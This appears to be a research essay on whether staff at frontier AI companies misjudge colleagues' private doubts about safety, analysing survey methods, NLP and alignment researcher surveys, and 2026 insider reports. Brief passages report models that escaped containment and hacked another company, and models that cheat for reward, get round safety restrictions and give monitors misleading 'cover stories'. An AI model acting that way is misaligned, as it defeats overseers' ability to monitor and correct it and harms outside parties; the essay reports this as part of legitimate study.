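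If a survey asks for people's own views first, they might lean further towards those views when they guess their colleagues'. In the earlier example, where everyone starts from the 15 per cent who speak up, leaning halfway towards their own side instead of a quarter of the way would raise the average guess from about 26 per cent to 37.5 per cent and shrink the prediction gap from about −34 points to −22.5. If the guess comes first, some people may adjust their own answer to fit in. Researchers can give each order to a random half of respondents and compare the results.

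When people guess what others think, they may reveal their own views. Market researchers sometimes ask what a "typical consumer" thinks for this reason, and Zaal and colleagues found that questions about other people reduced bias in 6 of 13 experiments. This complicates surveys that ask people for both their own view and a guess about their colleagues' views, because the two answers may not be equally biased. If 60 per cent of staff have doubts but only 40 per cent admit it, and the average guess is 40 per cent, the survey shows no prediction gap when the real one is −20 points.

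### Gaps that arise without any misreading

Uncertainty alone can produce a prediction gap. Suppose newcomers to a company have no idea how many colleagues doubt the schedule, so they treat every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely. Each then talks frankly with eight randomly chosen colleagues. By a standard rule of probability, a newcomer's best estimate of the share of doubters is the number she met plus one, divided by ten.

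If 10 per cent of staff have doubts, newcomers meet an average of 0.8 doubters in eight conversations, so their average estimate is 1.8 / 10, or 18 per cent. If 90 per cent have doubts, the average estimate is 82 per cent. Newcomers therefore appear to overestimate doubt by 8 points when it is rare and underestimate it by 8 points when it is common, although nobody has hidden anything or reasoned badly. With only two conversations each, their average estimates would be 30 and 70 per cent.

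If guesses drift towards 50 per cent, people will overestimate rare views and underestimate common ones, so this pattern in a survey is not necessarily evidence of a social illusion. But this drift can't move the average guess past 50 per cent. It could turn a true figure of 60 into an average guess of 55, but not into 25. An average guess well across the 50 per cent mark from the true figure therefore needs another explanation. People may have taken silence for agreement, or started from an assumption other than 50.

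Researchers can measure the drift by adding questions whose answers the company already knows, such as what percentage of staff have a doctorate or joined in the past year. If people guess 20 per cent when the answer is 10, a similar gap on a question about safety is no evidence of hidden opinion. (The comparison is rough, because people may know more about their colleagues' degrees than about their doubts.)

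Response bias, already a worry with the AI Impacts surveys, can also produce a false gap between private and predicted views. Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees have doubts, and staff correctly guess 30 per cent on average. If 40 per cent of the doubters reply to the survey but only 20 per cent of the others do, the researchers hear from 120 doubters and 140 others. They report that 46 per cent of staff have doubts and that staff underestimate this by 16 points, when the true gap is zero.

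If fear makes doubters less likely to reply, the survey will underestimate their share. For example, if 300 of 1,000 staff have doubts, and 20 per cent of them reply, against 40 per cent of the others, the survey finds 60 doubters among 340 people, or about 18 per cent. If staff also guess 18 per cent on average, their guess will look exactly right, although it is 12 points below the true figure of 30 per cent.

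A high response rate limits the error that missing replies can cause. If 80 per cent of staff reply, all honestly, and 60 per cent of them report doubts, the true share of staff with doubts is between 48 per cent (if none of the missing people have doubts) and 68 per cent (if all of them do). If only 10 per cent reply and the same proportion of them report doubts, the true share could be anywhere from 6 to 96 per cent.

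### A survey for a frontier company

AI researchers have answered paired questions about what they think and what they believe their colleagues think, and AIWI has surveyed insiders anonymously, but nobody appears to have put paired questions to the whole staff of a frontier company. Such a survey should cover one recent decision that staff know well. "Was the last round of dangerous-capability tests too short?" is better than a question about safety in general, because people who disagree about extinction may still agree about a test.

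Each person would answer for themselves and then guess how many of 100 colleagues in their division would privately agree. Half the staff would make the guess first. Everyone would also predict the average guess, because people may know about one another's doubts without realising that others know too.

The survey's designers would also ask doubters why they stay quiet, whether they have already objected, whether they would object if half the staff did so at the same time, and how many people they expect would join them. Another question would be whether they would support delaying a launch to test for longer while rivals carried on, or only if rivals delayed too.

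The invented percentages in the table show roughly what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Result | Doubt is hidden | Doubt is known, but pressure prevails | Colleagues disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who think the tests were too short | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Average guess at that figure | 25 | 57 | 25 |
| Doubters who have already objected | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Doubters who would support a delay even if rivals carried on | 80 | 20 | 70 |

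When asked whether they would object alongside half the staff, many doubters might say yes even at a company where everyone knows about the doubt, if each expects the others to be too afraid to speak. In that case people would guess their colleagues' views correctly but expect few of them to speak. Where doubt is hidden, people would underestimate how many colleagues have doubts and also expect few to speak.

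Most staff should get direct questions. Suppose 700 people reply, 200 using a spinner with p = 0.7 and 500 answering directly. The two estimates would have to differ by about 18 percentage points before the researchers could rule out chance, so the comparison would reveal only very widespread hiding of views. The company could learn more by raising the number of replies to 900, which may depend on who runs the survey. Staff are more likely to trust an outside group that they helped to choose and that has sole access to the answers. The group should also announce beforehand which totals it will publish, so that management can't withhold unwelcome ones or ask for a breakdown of a small team afterwards.

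## How well AI researchers have predicted one another's answers

At least two surveys have asked AI researchers both for their own views and for predictions of their colleagues' answers. A 2022 survey covered specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and a 2024 survey covered people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Neither set out to sample the staff of frontier companies, and both are dated because opinions in the field change quickly. But they offer the most direct evidence of how well AI researchers judge one another.

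### Language researchers in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) describes the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran from May to June 2022. The survey team wrote 32 contentious statements about the field and asked respondents whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with each one. There was no neutral option, but respondents could decline to answer or reject a statement as badly posed. After each group of statements, they guessed what percentage of their peers would agree at least weakly. They chose from five ranges (0–20 per cent, 20–40 per cent and so on), and the team averaged the guesses using the midpoint of each range.

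The survey defined these peers as everyone who had co-written at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body. The researchers counted 6,323 such people. The published results cover the 327 (about 5 per cent) who completed the survey.

These 327 people were not a random sample, because the researchers recruited them through Twitter, mailing lists, a conference and personal contacts. Of the respondents, 73 per cent worked in academia and 22 per cent in industry. People in the United States were overrepresented (58 per cent of respondents, compared with 35 per cent of ACL members), and people in Asia and the Pacific were underrepresented (8 per cent, compared with 26 per cent). The researchers gave $10 to charity for each response but offered no reward for accurate guesses.

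The table covers every statement about industry's influence, AGI or ethics, along with the most striking of the others. A minus sign again marks an underestimate. (The paper's charts and text differ by a few points on four statements, and the table follows the charts.)

| Statement, shortened | Agreed (%) | Predicted (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 77 | 61 | −16 |
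| Industry will produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years | 86 | 64 | −22 |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67 | 48 | −19 |
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17 | 47 | +30 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72 | 58 | −14 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests) | 88 | 65 | −23 |
| NLP should draw more on other disciplines | 82 | 53 | −29 |
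| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| Some important problems will require strong assumptions that experts build in | 51 | 37 | −14 |
| A top-five system of 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61 | 42 | −19 |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50 | 36 | −14 |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority | 58 | 56 | −2 |
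| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73 | 57 | −16 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36 | 37 | +1 |
| NLP research has done more good than harm so far | 89 | 73 | −16 |
| NLP research will do more good than harm in future | 87 | 71 | −16 |
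| It is unethical to build and release a system that is easy to misuse | 59 | 57 | −2 |
| Ethical considerations can conflict with scientific progress | 74 | 59 | −15 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25 | 47 | +22 |
| It is unethical to build systems that predict people's psychological characteristics | 48 | 55 | +7 |
| The carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern | 60 | 58 | −2 |
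| Governments should regulate NLP | 41 | 35 | −6 |

Researchers made their largest error about scaling, which means building bigger models and training them with more data and computing power. Only 17 per cent thought scaling would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average they guessed that 47 per cent did. Their average guess about the catastrophe statement was almost exactly right.

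Across all 32 statements, the average guess missed the true figure by about 12 points. Individual guesses were considerably less accurate, but many of their errors cancelled out in the average. In an earlier version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) reported that people who were completely confident in their guesses missed by 20.9 points on average, while those who were only slightly confident missed by 18.5. More confident researchers may therefore know no more about their colleagues' views than less confident ones.

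### Which errors are more than drift

Many of these results could arise because guesses drift towards 50 per cent, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. As a rough yardstick, suppose that every average guess lay halfway between the true figure and 50. Researchers would then have guessed 69 per cent for the statement about benchmarks (they guessed 65), 68 for industry's papers (64), about 70 for the good that NLP had done (73) and about 62 for change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution (57). The actual guesses were close to these, so their large gaps from the true figures need no special explanation.

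The guesses for three other statements are harder to explain this way. The yardstick gives about 34 per cent for the statement that scaling will solve practically everything, but researchers guessed 47. It gives 66 for drawing on other disciplines, against a guess of 53, and 38 for solving ethical problems with better data, against a guess of 47. Researchers seem to have been mistaken about their colleagues' views on these subjects as well as unsure of them. Only 11 per cent put support for drawing on other disciplines in the correct range.

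Drift towards 50 per cent can't explain other guesses, which were on the opposite side of 50 per cent from the true figure or further from 50 than it was. Half of respondents thought that some problems would require explicit linguistic structure, but the average guess was 38 per cent. The guesses about built-in assumptions, explainable models and the influence of linguistics on future systems follow the same pattern, with gaps of 14 to 19 points. The guess about dubious research does too, though it was only just below 50 per cent.

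Most of these errors were in the same direction. In 2022, NLP researchers overestimated their colleagues' commitment to the dominant approach and underestimated their criticism of the field's work. Two-thirds of respondents thought that most published NLP research was of dubious value, but the average guess was that slightly under half would say so. This looks a lot like hidden doubt. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may keep quiet in public, or that people may hear them but think them unrepresentative. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and the doubts concern the quality of the science rather than its safety.

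The make-up of the sample could explain part of the errors, since respondents were guessing about all 6,323 of their peers and only 327 of these answered. For example, 82 per cent of academics thought that private firms had too much influence, compared with 58 per cent of people in industry, so respondents who pictured a field with more industry researchers than the sample had would have made lower guesses. But if both groups of respondents were typical, seven-eighths of the field would have to work in industry for the true figure to match the average guess of 61 per cent. On the same assumption, even a field made up entirely of industry researchers would show 68 per cent support for drawing on other disciplines, well above the guess of 53 per cent.

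### How much the accurate guesses show

The small gaps on AGI may also overstate how well respondents knew their colleagues' views. About 57 per cent of respondents thought that recent work was a step towards AGI, so anyone with no idea what colleagues thought could have come close by guessing "about half".

The average guess of 37 per cent for catastrophe may have been accurate partly by luck, though it looks more impressive because it is further from the middle. On nine of the 32 statements, the average guess fell between 35 and 38 per cent, while the true figures ranged from 30 to 51. People may have guessed something in the thirties whenever a statement sounded like a minority view. The averages are also imprecise because people's guesses were recorded in five ranges. If everyone had correctly put the catastrophe figure between 20 and 40 per cent, the average would have been 30, which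 is less accurate than the actual average.

An average can be accurate even when many of the individual guesses are far off. The average estimate of support for government regulation was only 6 percentage points too low, but 31 per cent of respondents thought that fewer than a fifth of their peers supported it.

Respondents also disagreed about what the catastrophe statement meant. Some thought it ridiculous because nobody would give an AI control of nuclear weapons, while others imagined a faulty warning system misleading people during a crisis. A commenter on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, an online summary by one of the organisers, pointed out that "plausible" might mean a 1 per cent chance to one person and "not impossible" to another. Researchers who correctly guessed the percentage of colleagues who agreed with the statement could therefore still have been wrong about how worried those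 colleagues were.

Even so, the results count against the idea that these researchers greatly misjudge their colleagues' views on AGI. If most of them had privately worried about it while thinking that hardly anyone else did, their average guess at the share of colleagues who favoured making it a priority would have been far below 56 per cent. Michael and colleagues add that publishing the figures lets researchers know that others also know the subject is controversial, which is a step towards common knowledge.

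People outside a field may judge its members' views less accurately. Another commenter on the online summary had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or to think it could be catastrophic, and had shared the respondents' mistake about scaling.

### Alignment researchers in 2024

The later survey comes from AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report the answers of about 125 alignment researchers. They recruited almost all of them with a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40 per cent had been involved in the field for two years or more. The sample included at least one employee each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

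Respondents first rated statements of the form "I think X" on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. They then rated "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X" on the same scale.

Respondents were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising, perhaps because people reveal such preferences through the projects they choose and the papers they publish. The favourites were evaluations, which test what models can do, and interpretability, which studies how models work inside. More theoretical work came last.

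They did worse on several questions of outlook:

- Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought the community did.
- Most rejected the idea that alignment research and work on AI capabilities (making systems more powerful) are mutually exclusive goals, but they thought the community accepted it.
- They were more hopeful than they expected one another to be about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.
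- They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much the community valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much it valued hard work and collaboration.

The first three errors all made colleagues seem more alarmed, or more uncompromising, than they were. The hidden-doubt explanation would predict the opposite, but these were people who had chosen to work on AI risk. A newcomer to this community who thought AGI was a long way off might have kept quiet about it.

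These results cannot be expressed as prediction gaps in percentage points, because AE Studio asked what the community believed "as a whole" rather than what share of it agreed. That makes some apparent errors hard to judge. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers strongly agree with a statement (5 points each) and the other 60 somewhat disagree (2 points each). Most of them disagree, yet the average score is 3.2, slightly on the side of agreement. Someone who knew these figures could reasonably say either that the community believed the statement or that it did not. Berg and colleagues suggest a future survey could ask people to predict the full spread of answers, which would solve this problem.

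The paper describes its findings as a false consensus effect, but the errors about AGI and capabilities look more like pluralistic ignorance, because most respondents expected their colleagues to disagree with them.

One possible reason is that respondents were thinking of the community's best-known members. A common complaint in their written comments, which AE Studio summarised with a language model, was that the community was small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers. If those thinkers expected AGI soon and wrote about it often, readers could easily have mistaken their view for everyone's. The sample may also have differed from the community that respondents had in mind, since people who answer a forum post may not resemble those who ignore it.

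### Disagreeing with the "typical" researcher

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked respondents how much they disagreed with "the typical AI researcher" about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They could answer "a lot", "a moderate amount" or "not much", and more than half chose "not much". But their forecasts varied a great deal. AI Impacts' combined forecast for researchers who had studied in Asia was about 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

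AI Impacts concluded that researchers did not seem to know how much their predictions varied, which may be right, but the question is too vague to prove it. Half of any group falls between its lower and upper quartiles, so about half the researchers could truthfully say that they were closer to the typical forecast than the rest. Whether they were close enough to disagree "not much" depends on whether a difference of, say, 15 years is considered large. The survey's organisers repeated most of their questions six years later, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives no result for this one.

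AI Impacts also invited readers of its blog about AI forecasts to predict the median answers before it published the 2016 results (Grace, 2016). This could have tested what those readers believed about researchers, but not what researchers believed about each other.

### Whether "safety" was a toxic word

An insider's impression of a field can differ sharply from a survey of it. In 2022, an online description of the machine-learning field claimed that "safety" and "value alignment" were generally toxic words there, and that people often dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction. A reader objected that this seemed to conflict with the 2016 survey. In that survey, two-thirds of respondents had said that an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed to at least a moderately important problem. (Russell argues that a capable system may do great harm by pursuing goals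 that leave out something people care about.)

One of the people who made the claim replied that it rested mainly on a colleague's years of experience in the field, and that surveys do not always capture how people feel about a research area or the people who work in it. Someone could also call Russell's problem important without thinking that anyone should work on it now. More than 60 per cent of respondents in 2016 rated work on it as less valuable than work on other problems in AI.

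This last point was much weaker by the time AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022. Only 40 per cent of respondents then gave work on Russell's problem that low rating, and 82 per cent called the problem at least moderately important. The share who wanted society to prioritise safety research more had risen from 49 to 69 per cent.

The point about feelings is harder to dismiss. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly enough to include making algorithms easier to interpret and formally verifying that systems behave as intended. A researcher could want more of that work and still find a talk about superintelligence silly. According to the original claim itself, "safety" was becoming respectable through its association with reliability. So the word could have carried a stigma while most researchers supported much of the work.

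If so, someone who judged the field by its jokes would have underestimated support for safety. AI Impacts had raised a similar difficulty in 2016, noting that worried voices could be "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". But AI Impacts did not ask respondents to predict one another's support for safety research, so nobody knows whether the stigma misled the field as a whole or only a few people who felt it strongly. The closest evidence is the NLP survey from the same summer, in which researchers' average guess about their colleagues' support for prioritizing AGI and its risks was 2 points too low.

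### Statements about risky practices

Hardly any of the predictions concern a risky development practice. The closest in the NLP survey is the guess about how many researchers agree that it is unethical to build and release a system that is easy to misuse. The guess was only 2 points too low, so there is no sign that the majority who disapproved believed that few colleagues agreed with them. But the statement is so general that a researcher could agree with it and still think a particular model was safe enough to release after a week of testing.

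The guesses about regulation do hint at hidden support for restraint, since 41 per cent of respondents wanted governments to regulate NLP and the average guess was 35 per cent. Drift towards 50 per cent can't explain this gap, because it would have raised the average guess. But the gap is small enough that the five ranges could have produced it, and with 327 respondents the true figure could easily be 5 points higher or lower.

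On the ethical statements with larger errors, researchers overestimated how complacent their colleagues were about fixing ethical problems with better data, but also slightly overestimated how ready they were to condemn systems that predict psychological characteristics. They also underestimated how many colleagues thought that NLP did more good than harm, although drift could explain this.

Some people in alignment consider it risky to do alignment research that has some chance of also advancing AI capabilities. AE Studio asked respondents to rate the statement that nobody should do such research. They generally disagreed with it but expected the community to agree. Because researchers overestimated their colleagues' objections to the practice, publishing everyone's private views might have made people more comfortable with it.

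More than 60 per cent of AE Studio's respondents also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Berg and colleagues do not discuss whether respondents expected that much support, although this would have been the survey's most useful comparison for studying hidden doubt. AE Studio has released the anonymised answers, so if respondents did predict the community's view of a pause, other researchers can check how accurate their predictions were.

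More recent surveys, such as Field's, have mostly covered researchers' own views. A newer paired survey may exist that attracted little notice. If not, the best available figures on how AI researchers judge their colleagues predate GPT-4 for NLP, and for alignment they come from a few weeks of answers to a forum post.

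## What staff at frontier companies say in private

Staff at frontier companies have told journalists and campaigners a lot about their doubts, especially since the summer of 2026. Their accounts are more recent than the paired surveys of language and alignment researchers, and they come from the companies that train the most capable models. But those who talk are not a random sample of staff, and very few have estimated what share of their colleagues agree with them.

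### Reactions to a resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. His former colleagues immediately began discussing his posts. According to a New York Times account republished by The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat: "It's what we've all been saying. It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public and that this was a good thing.

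A dozen employees at several companies told the reporters that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were discussing the posts in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six said some workers were urging top executives to pause development. Nine said staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already gathered to discuss what to do after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped containment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Many at those gatherings agreed that the industry was building AI too quickly.

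The messages are evidence against hidden doubt, at least among the people in that chat. Someone who thought she was nearly alone in her fears should have been surprised to see a colleague share them, but these employees wrote as if they had heard such fears before. Everyone who reads a message in a group chat can also see who else is there to read it, so the members' doubts may have been close to common knowledge among them.

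In the same week, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. The coalition would appeal to people who already know they have allies but lack power, as would be the case if competition and penalties prevail. It could also help isolated doubters find one another.

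Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the reporters that people had long feared seeming "too alarmist, too extreme", and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". After Coxon's posts, safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI and an employee of Google DeepMind published their own warnings. But Leahy was talking about what people say in public, and an engineer can speak freely in private for years and still not want her name attached to a prediction of human extinction.

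### Who joins the chats

People choose to join a group chat about AI risk, so its members can know one another's views well and still misjudge opinion across the company. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 staff think development is too fast. If 100 of them join a chat for worried staff, along with ten curious colleagues who disagree, 91 per cent of its members think development is too fast, compared with 20 per cent of the company.

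Suppose the members allow for this, but not enough, and guess that 60 per cent of the company agrees with them. The other 890 people hear little about the subject and guess 10 per cent. The average guess is then 15.5 per cent, fairly close to the true figure of 20. But the members' guess is three times the true figure and everyone else's is half of it, and a survey that reported only the average would miss both errors. The 100 doubters who never joined the chat could each feel almost alone, while those in it think most of the company agrees with them.

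Members might also misjudge each other. A person who is only mildly worried may keep quiet in a chat full of people who talk about extinction, and the others may take her silence for agreement. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey similarly expected their colleagues to be more alarmed or uncompromising than they actually were.

### Composure in the press

Coxon described his colleagues' views as well as his own, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two replies from Anthropic staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing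 all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads research on how people can supervise very capable AI, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

If Coxon is right, some senior staff understate their fears to outsiders without misleading the colleagues who hear them in private. They could still mislead a junior engineer who knows her bosses' opinions mainly from public interviews.

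Critics of the companies suspect that insiders exaggerate the danger to raise their employers' valuations and to invite regulation that would help the largest companies. The group chat is some evidence against this, because colleagues talking among themselves have no outside audience to persuade. Axios also reports that dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly "spooked" in conversations over several months, though a sceptic could object that these people were talking to reporters.

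Coxon and those who answered him did not say how many of their colleagues held the belief, or how strongly. Two people who put the chance of extinction at 2 per cent and 50 per cent might both say that AI "could" kill everyone, yet disagree about whether to slow down.

### Models that staff think too dangerous to release

In November 2026, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills's sources said these models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests.

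They gave two main reasons. First, companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at collecting the reward by cheating, which can include getting round safety restrictions. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or produce a misleading "cover story" for the people who monitor it.

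The staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. They also debated whether to keep the best models for internal use. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, a summary of the Axios report, notes that researchers also see dangers in internal testing and use. People who argue about these questions at work are not hiding all their doubts from one another, so this part of the report fits real disagreement better than hidden doubt.

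Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, some of them outside the companies. That is a lot of sources for a news story, but they are weak evidence of how common the view is. She might well have written the same article whether 2 per cent or 60 per cent of staff thought the models too dangerous to release. If the two companies had 8,000 staff between them, even 2 per cent would be 160 people for a reporter to find.

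An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that a model could be dangerous even if it never left the company, and that Anthropic might accept costly delays. The company also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

These replies matter because the models were still unreleased. A company that holds back a model its staff think is unsafe is not continuing a risky development practice despite their doubts, at least in its release decision. Training an even stronger model before anyone knows how to control the last one would be a better example, and the staff were split on that question.

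Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that senior people worry more. He may have meant senior researchers rather than the executives who decide on launches, or executives may worry a lot about extinction but less about the next model.

A third possibility is that the employees have misjudged their executives by assuming that anyone who decides to carry on isn't worried. In the first of the two games described earlier, an executive would race however worried she was. Sam Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting in September that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two attendees who spoke to reporters for an article carried by The Irish Times. We would expect a worried executive in that game to say this, though a less worried one could say it too.

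### On camera and off the record

The people in Palisade Research's filmed interviews gave their names, so the views they expressed are public, even if they also hold them privately. The interviews show that some current and former staff will state serious fears openly, but not what their more cautious colleagues would say. Palisade also did not choose the interviewees at random.

Some people also appear in more than one account. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of Palisade's interviewees, had signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. The New York Times and Axios both quoted Hubinger in September, and Mills cited another of his posts in November. Anonymous sources may overlap too, so adding the dozen people in one article to the two dozen in the other could count some of them twice.

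The journalist Jasmine Sun has come closer to learning what researchers would say if nobody could trace their answers. In a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi about her hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier companies, some of them friends or acquaintances and others strangers. She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them said they had no idea, and that there might not be many jobs left.

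Sun describes a "quiet consensus" among libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics that AI will soon displace a great many workers. The agreement is striking because she did not recruit only worried people. But it concerns jobs rather than safety tests or release dates, and she does not report whether the researchers knew their colleagues agreed.

Sun also describes a reason to hide doubts. In Silicon Valley, "doomer" has become a low-status label for people who want to slow down or regulate technology, and she thinks it discourages young people from working on safety. She says technical safety research carries less stigma, partly because eminent scientists have warned of the risks. If so, engineers on product teams might hide worries that their colleagues on the safety team would voice, and most of the worries voiced at the company would come from the safety team.

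Some insiders have leaked complaints about particular practices. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up* collects 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which people raised concerns anonymously through journalists. In April 2025, for example, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. This is nearly identical to the shortened test described above as a risky development practice, and it shows that at least a few people at the company objected to it. AIWI selected the cases from more than 70, using public sources, and did not ask the companies to confirm them.

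Another of these cases suggests how a company could make its staff worse at judging one another. In February 2026, according to AIWI, OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to compare news stories containing leaked information with internal messages, emails and documents, to identify which employees had seen that information. An engineer who knows this has a reason to keep her doubts out of office messages even if she doesn't intend to leak anything. Her colleagues are then less likely to learn that they agree with her.

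### A marketing agency's survey

An October 2026 survey, reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), found that 82 per cent of "AI workers" had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Fifty-four per cent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent mentioned fear of losing equity.

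The survey comes from Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. "AI workers" could mean anyone from a researcher who trains frontier models to a chatbot salesperson, so the results cannot represent frontier companies unless most of the sample worked at them. The question also combines very different concerns. Someone who thought a sales demonstration exaggerated a product's accuracy, and said nothing, would count towards the 82 per cent, as would someone who feared that a model could help build a weapon. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do, so concerns about exaggeration may have been common.

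Asking whether something has ever happened can also make it sound more frequent than it is. Suppose every worker has had 20 such concerns and raised each with probability 11/12. The chance of raising all 20 is (11/12)²⁰, or about 18 per cent, so 82 per cent of workers would have kept quiet at least once. About 51 per cent would have kept quiet more than once, which is close to the survey's 54 per cent. Roughly these results could therefore come from a workforce that raises more than nine in ten of its concerns, or from one whose members had only a few concerns and usually kept quiet about them.

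The reasons people gave for keeping quiet fit the view that penalties silence doubters. If the 42 per cent refers only to those who had kept quiet, about a third of all respondents did so for fear of being blacklisted. But these respondents, like the insiders who told AIWI they feared the consequences of reporting, may have misjudged how many allies they had.

The survey also found that 72 per cent would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities. That is about twice the 34 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents who preferred a slower pace in December 2024. Opinion may have shifted considerably in two years, but the two surveys had different respondents and questions. A person might also sign a memorandum that bound every company without wanting her own to stop first.

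### A survey open only to frontier staff

AIWI developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University that it says is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The core questions take about five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. The survey covers what concerns people know of that someone could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for reporting them.

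An anonymous survey that anyone can find online has to keep impostors out. If 300 real employees answered and 30 per cent had doubts, 60 campaigners posing as employees, 90 per cent of whom claimed doubts, would raise the figure to 40 per cent. AIWI therefore controls how people reach the survey, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for contradictory replies.

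The same checks make it harder to promise complete anonymity. AIWI records no network addresses, lets people skip any question, including the one about their employer, and advises them to use a personal device. On its page, it promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but an engineer who already suspects that reporting channels are traps could easily notice the discrepancy and decide not to take the survey.

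AIWI has promised a report on its survey but does not appear to have published the results yet. The results could show which concerns and obstacles insiders mention most, though people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may have more concerns than those who ignore it. AIWI does not intend to compare companies. The topics it lists do not include what insiders think their colleagues believe, so the survey will probably not show how accurately they judge each other's views.

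### Everyone else

Most staff at a frontier company have presumably not joined a coalition, talked to a reporter or appeared on film. They include people who work on data centres, sales and billing, and researchers who are simply busy. Some evidence suggests that many of them were fairly relaxed about AI, at least in 2024. In the UCL survey that year, respondents in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. But the survey covered industry in general and took place long before the events of 2026.

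Workers at AI companies already had safety concerns in March 2024, when Time's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* covered a report on them commissioned by the US government. Several outsiders think that worry grew quickly in 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the companies began to shift in June. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, the chief executive of Every, as saying in August that researchers had "a lot of real concern internally". In September the investor Roy Bahat told the New York Times that sober researchers were "now sounding terrified". All three were describing people they happened to talk to, so they may have noticed a real change or just heard more from those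 who were already worried.

If opinion did change that fast, staff could underestimate one another's doubts even if nobody hid their views. Suppose the share of a team who doubt the release schedule jumped from 20 to 60 per cent three months ago, and members judge by the past year's conversations, giving each month equal weight. Their average guess would be (9 × 20 + 3 × 60) / 12, or 30 per cent, which is a prediction gap of −30 points. The gap would close within nine months if people kept talking and opinion stayed at 60 per cent.

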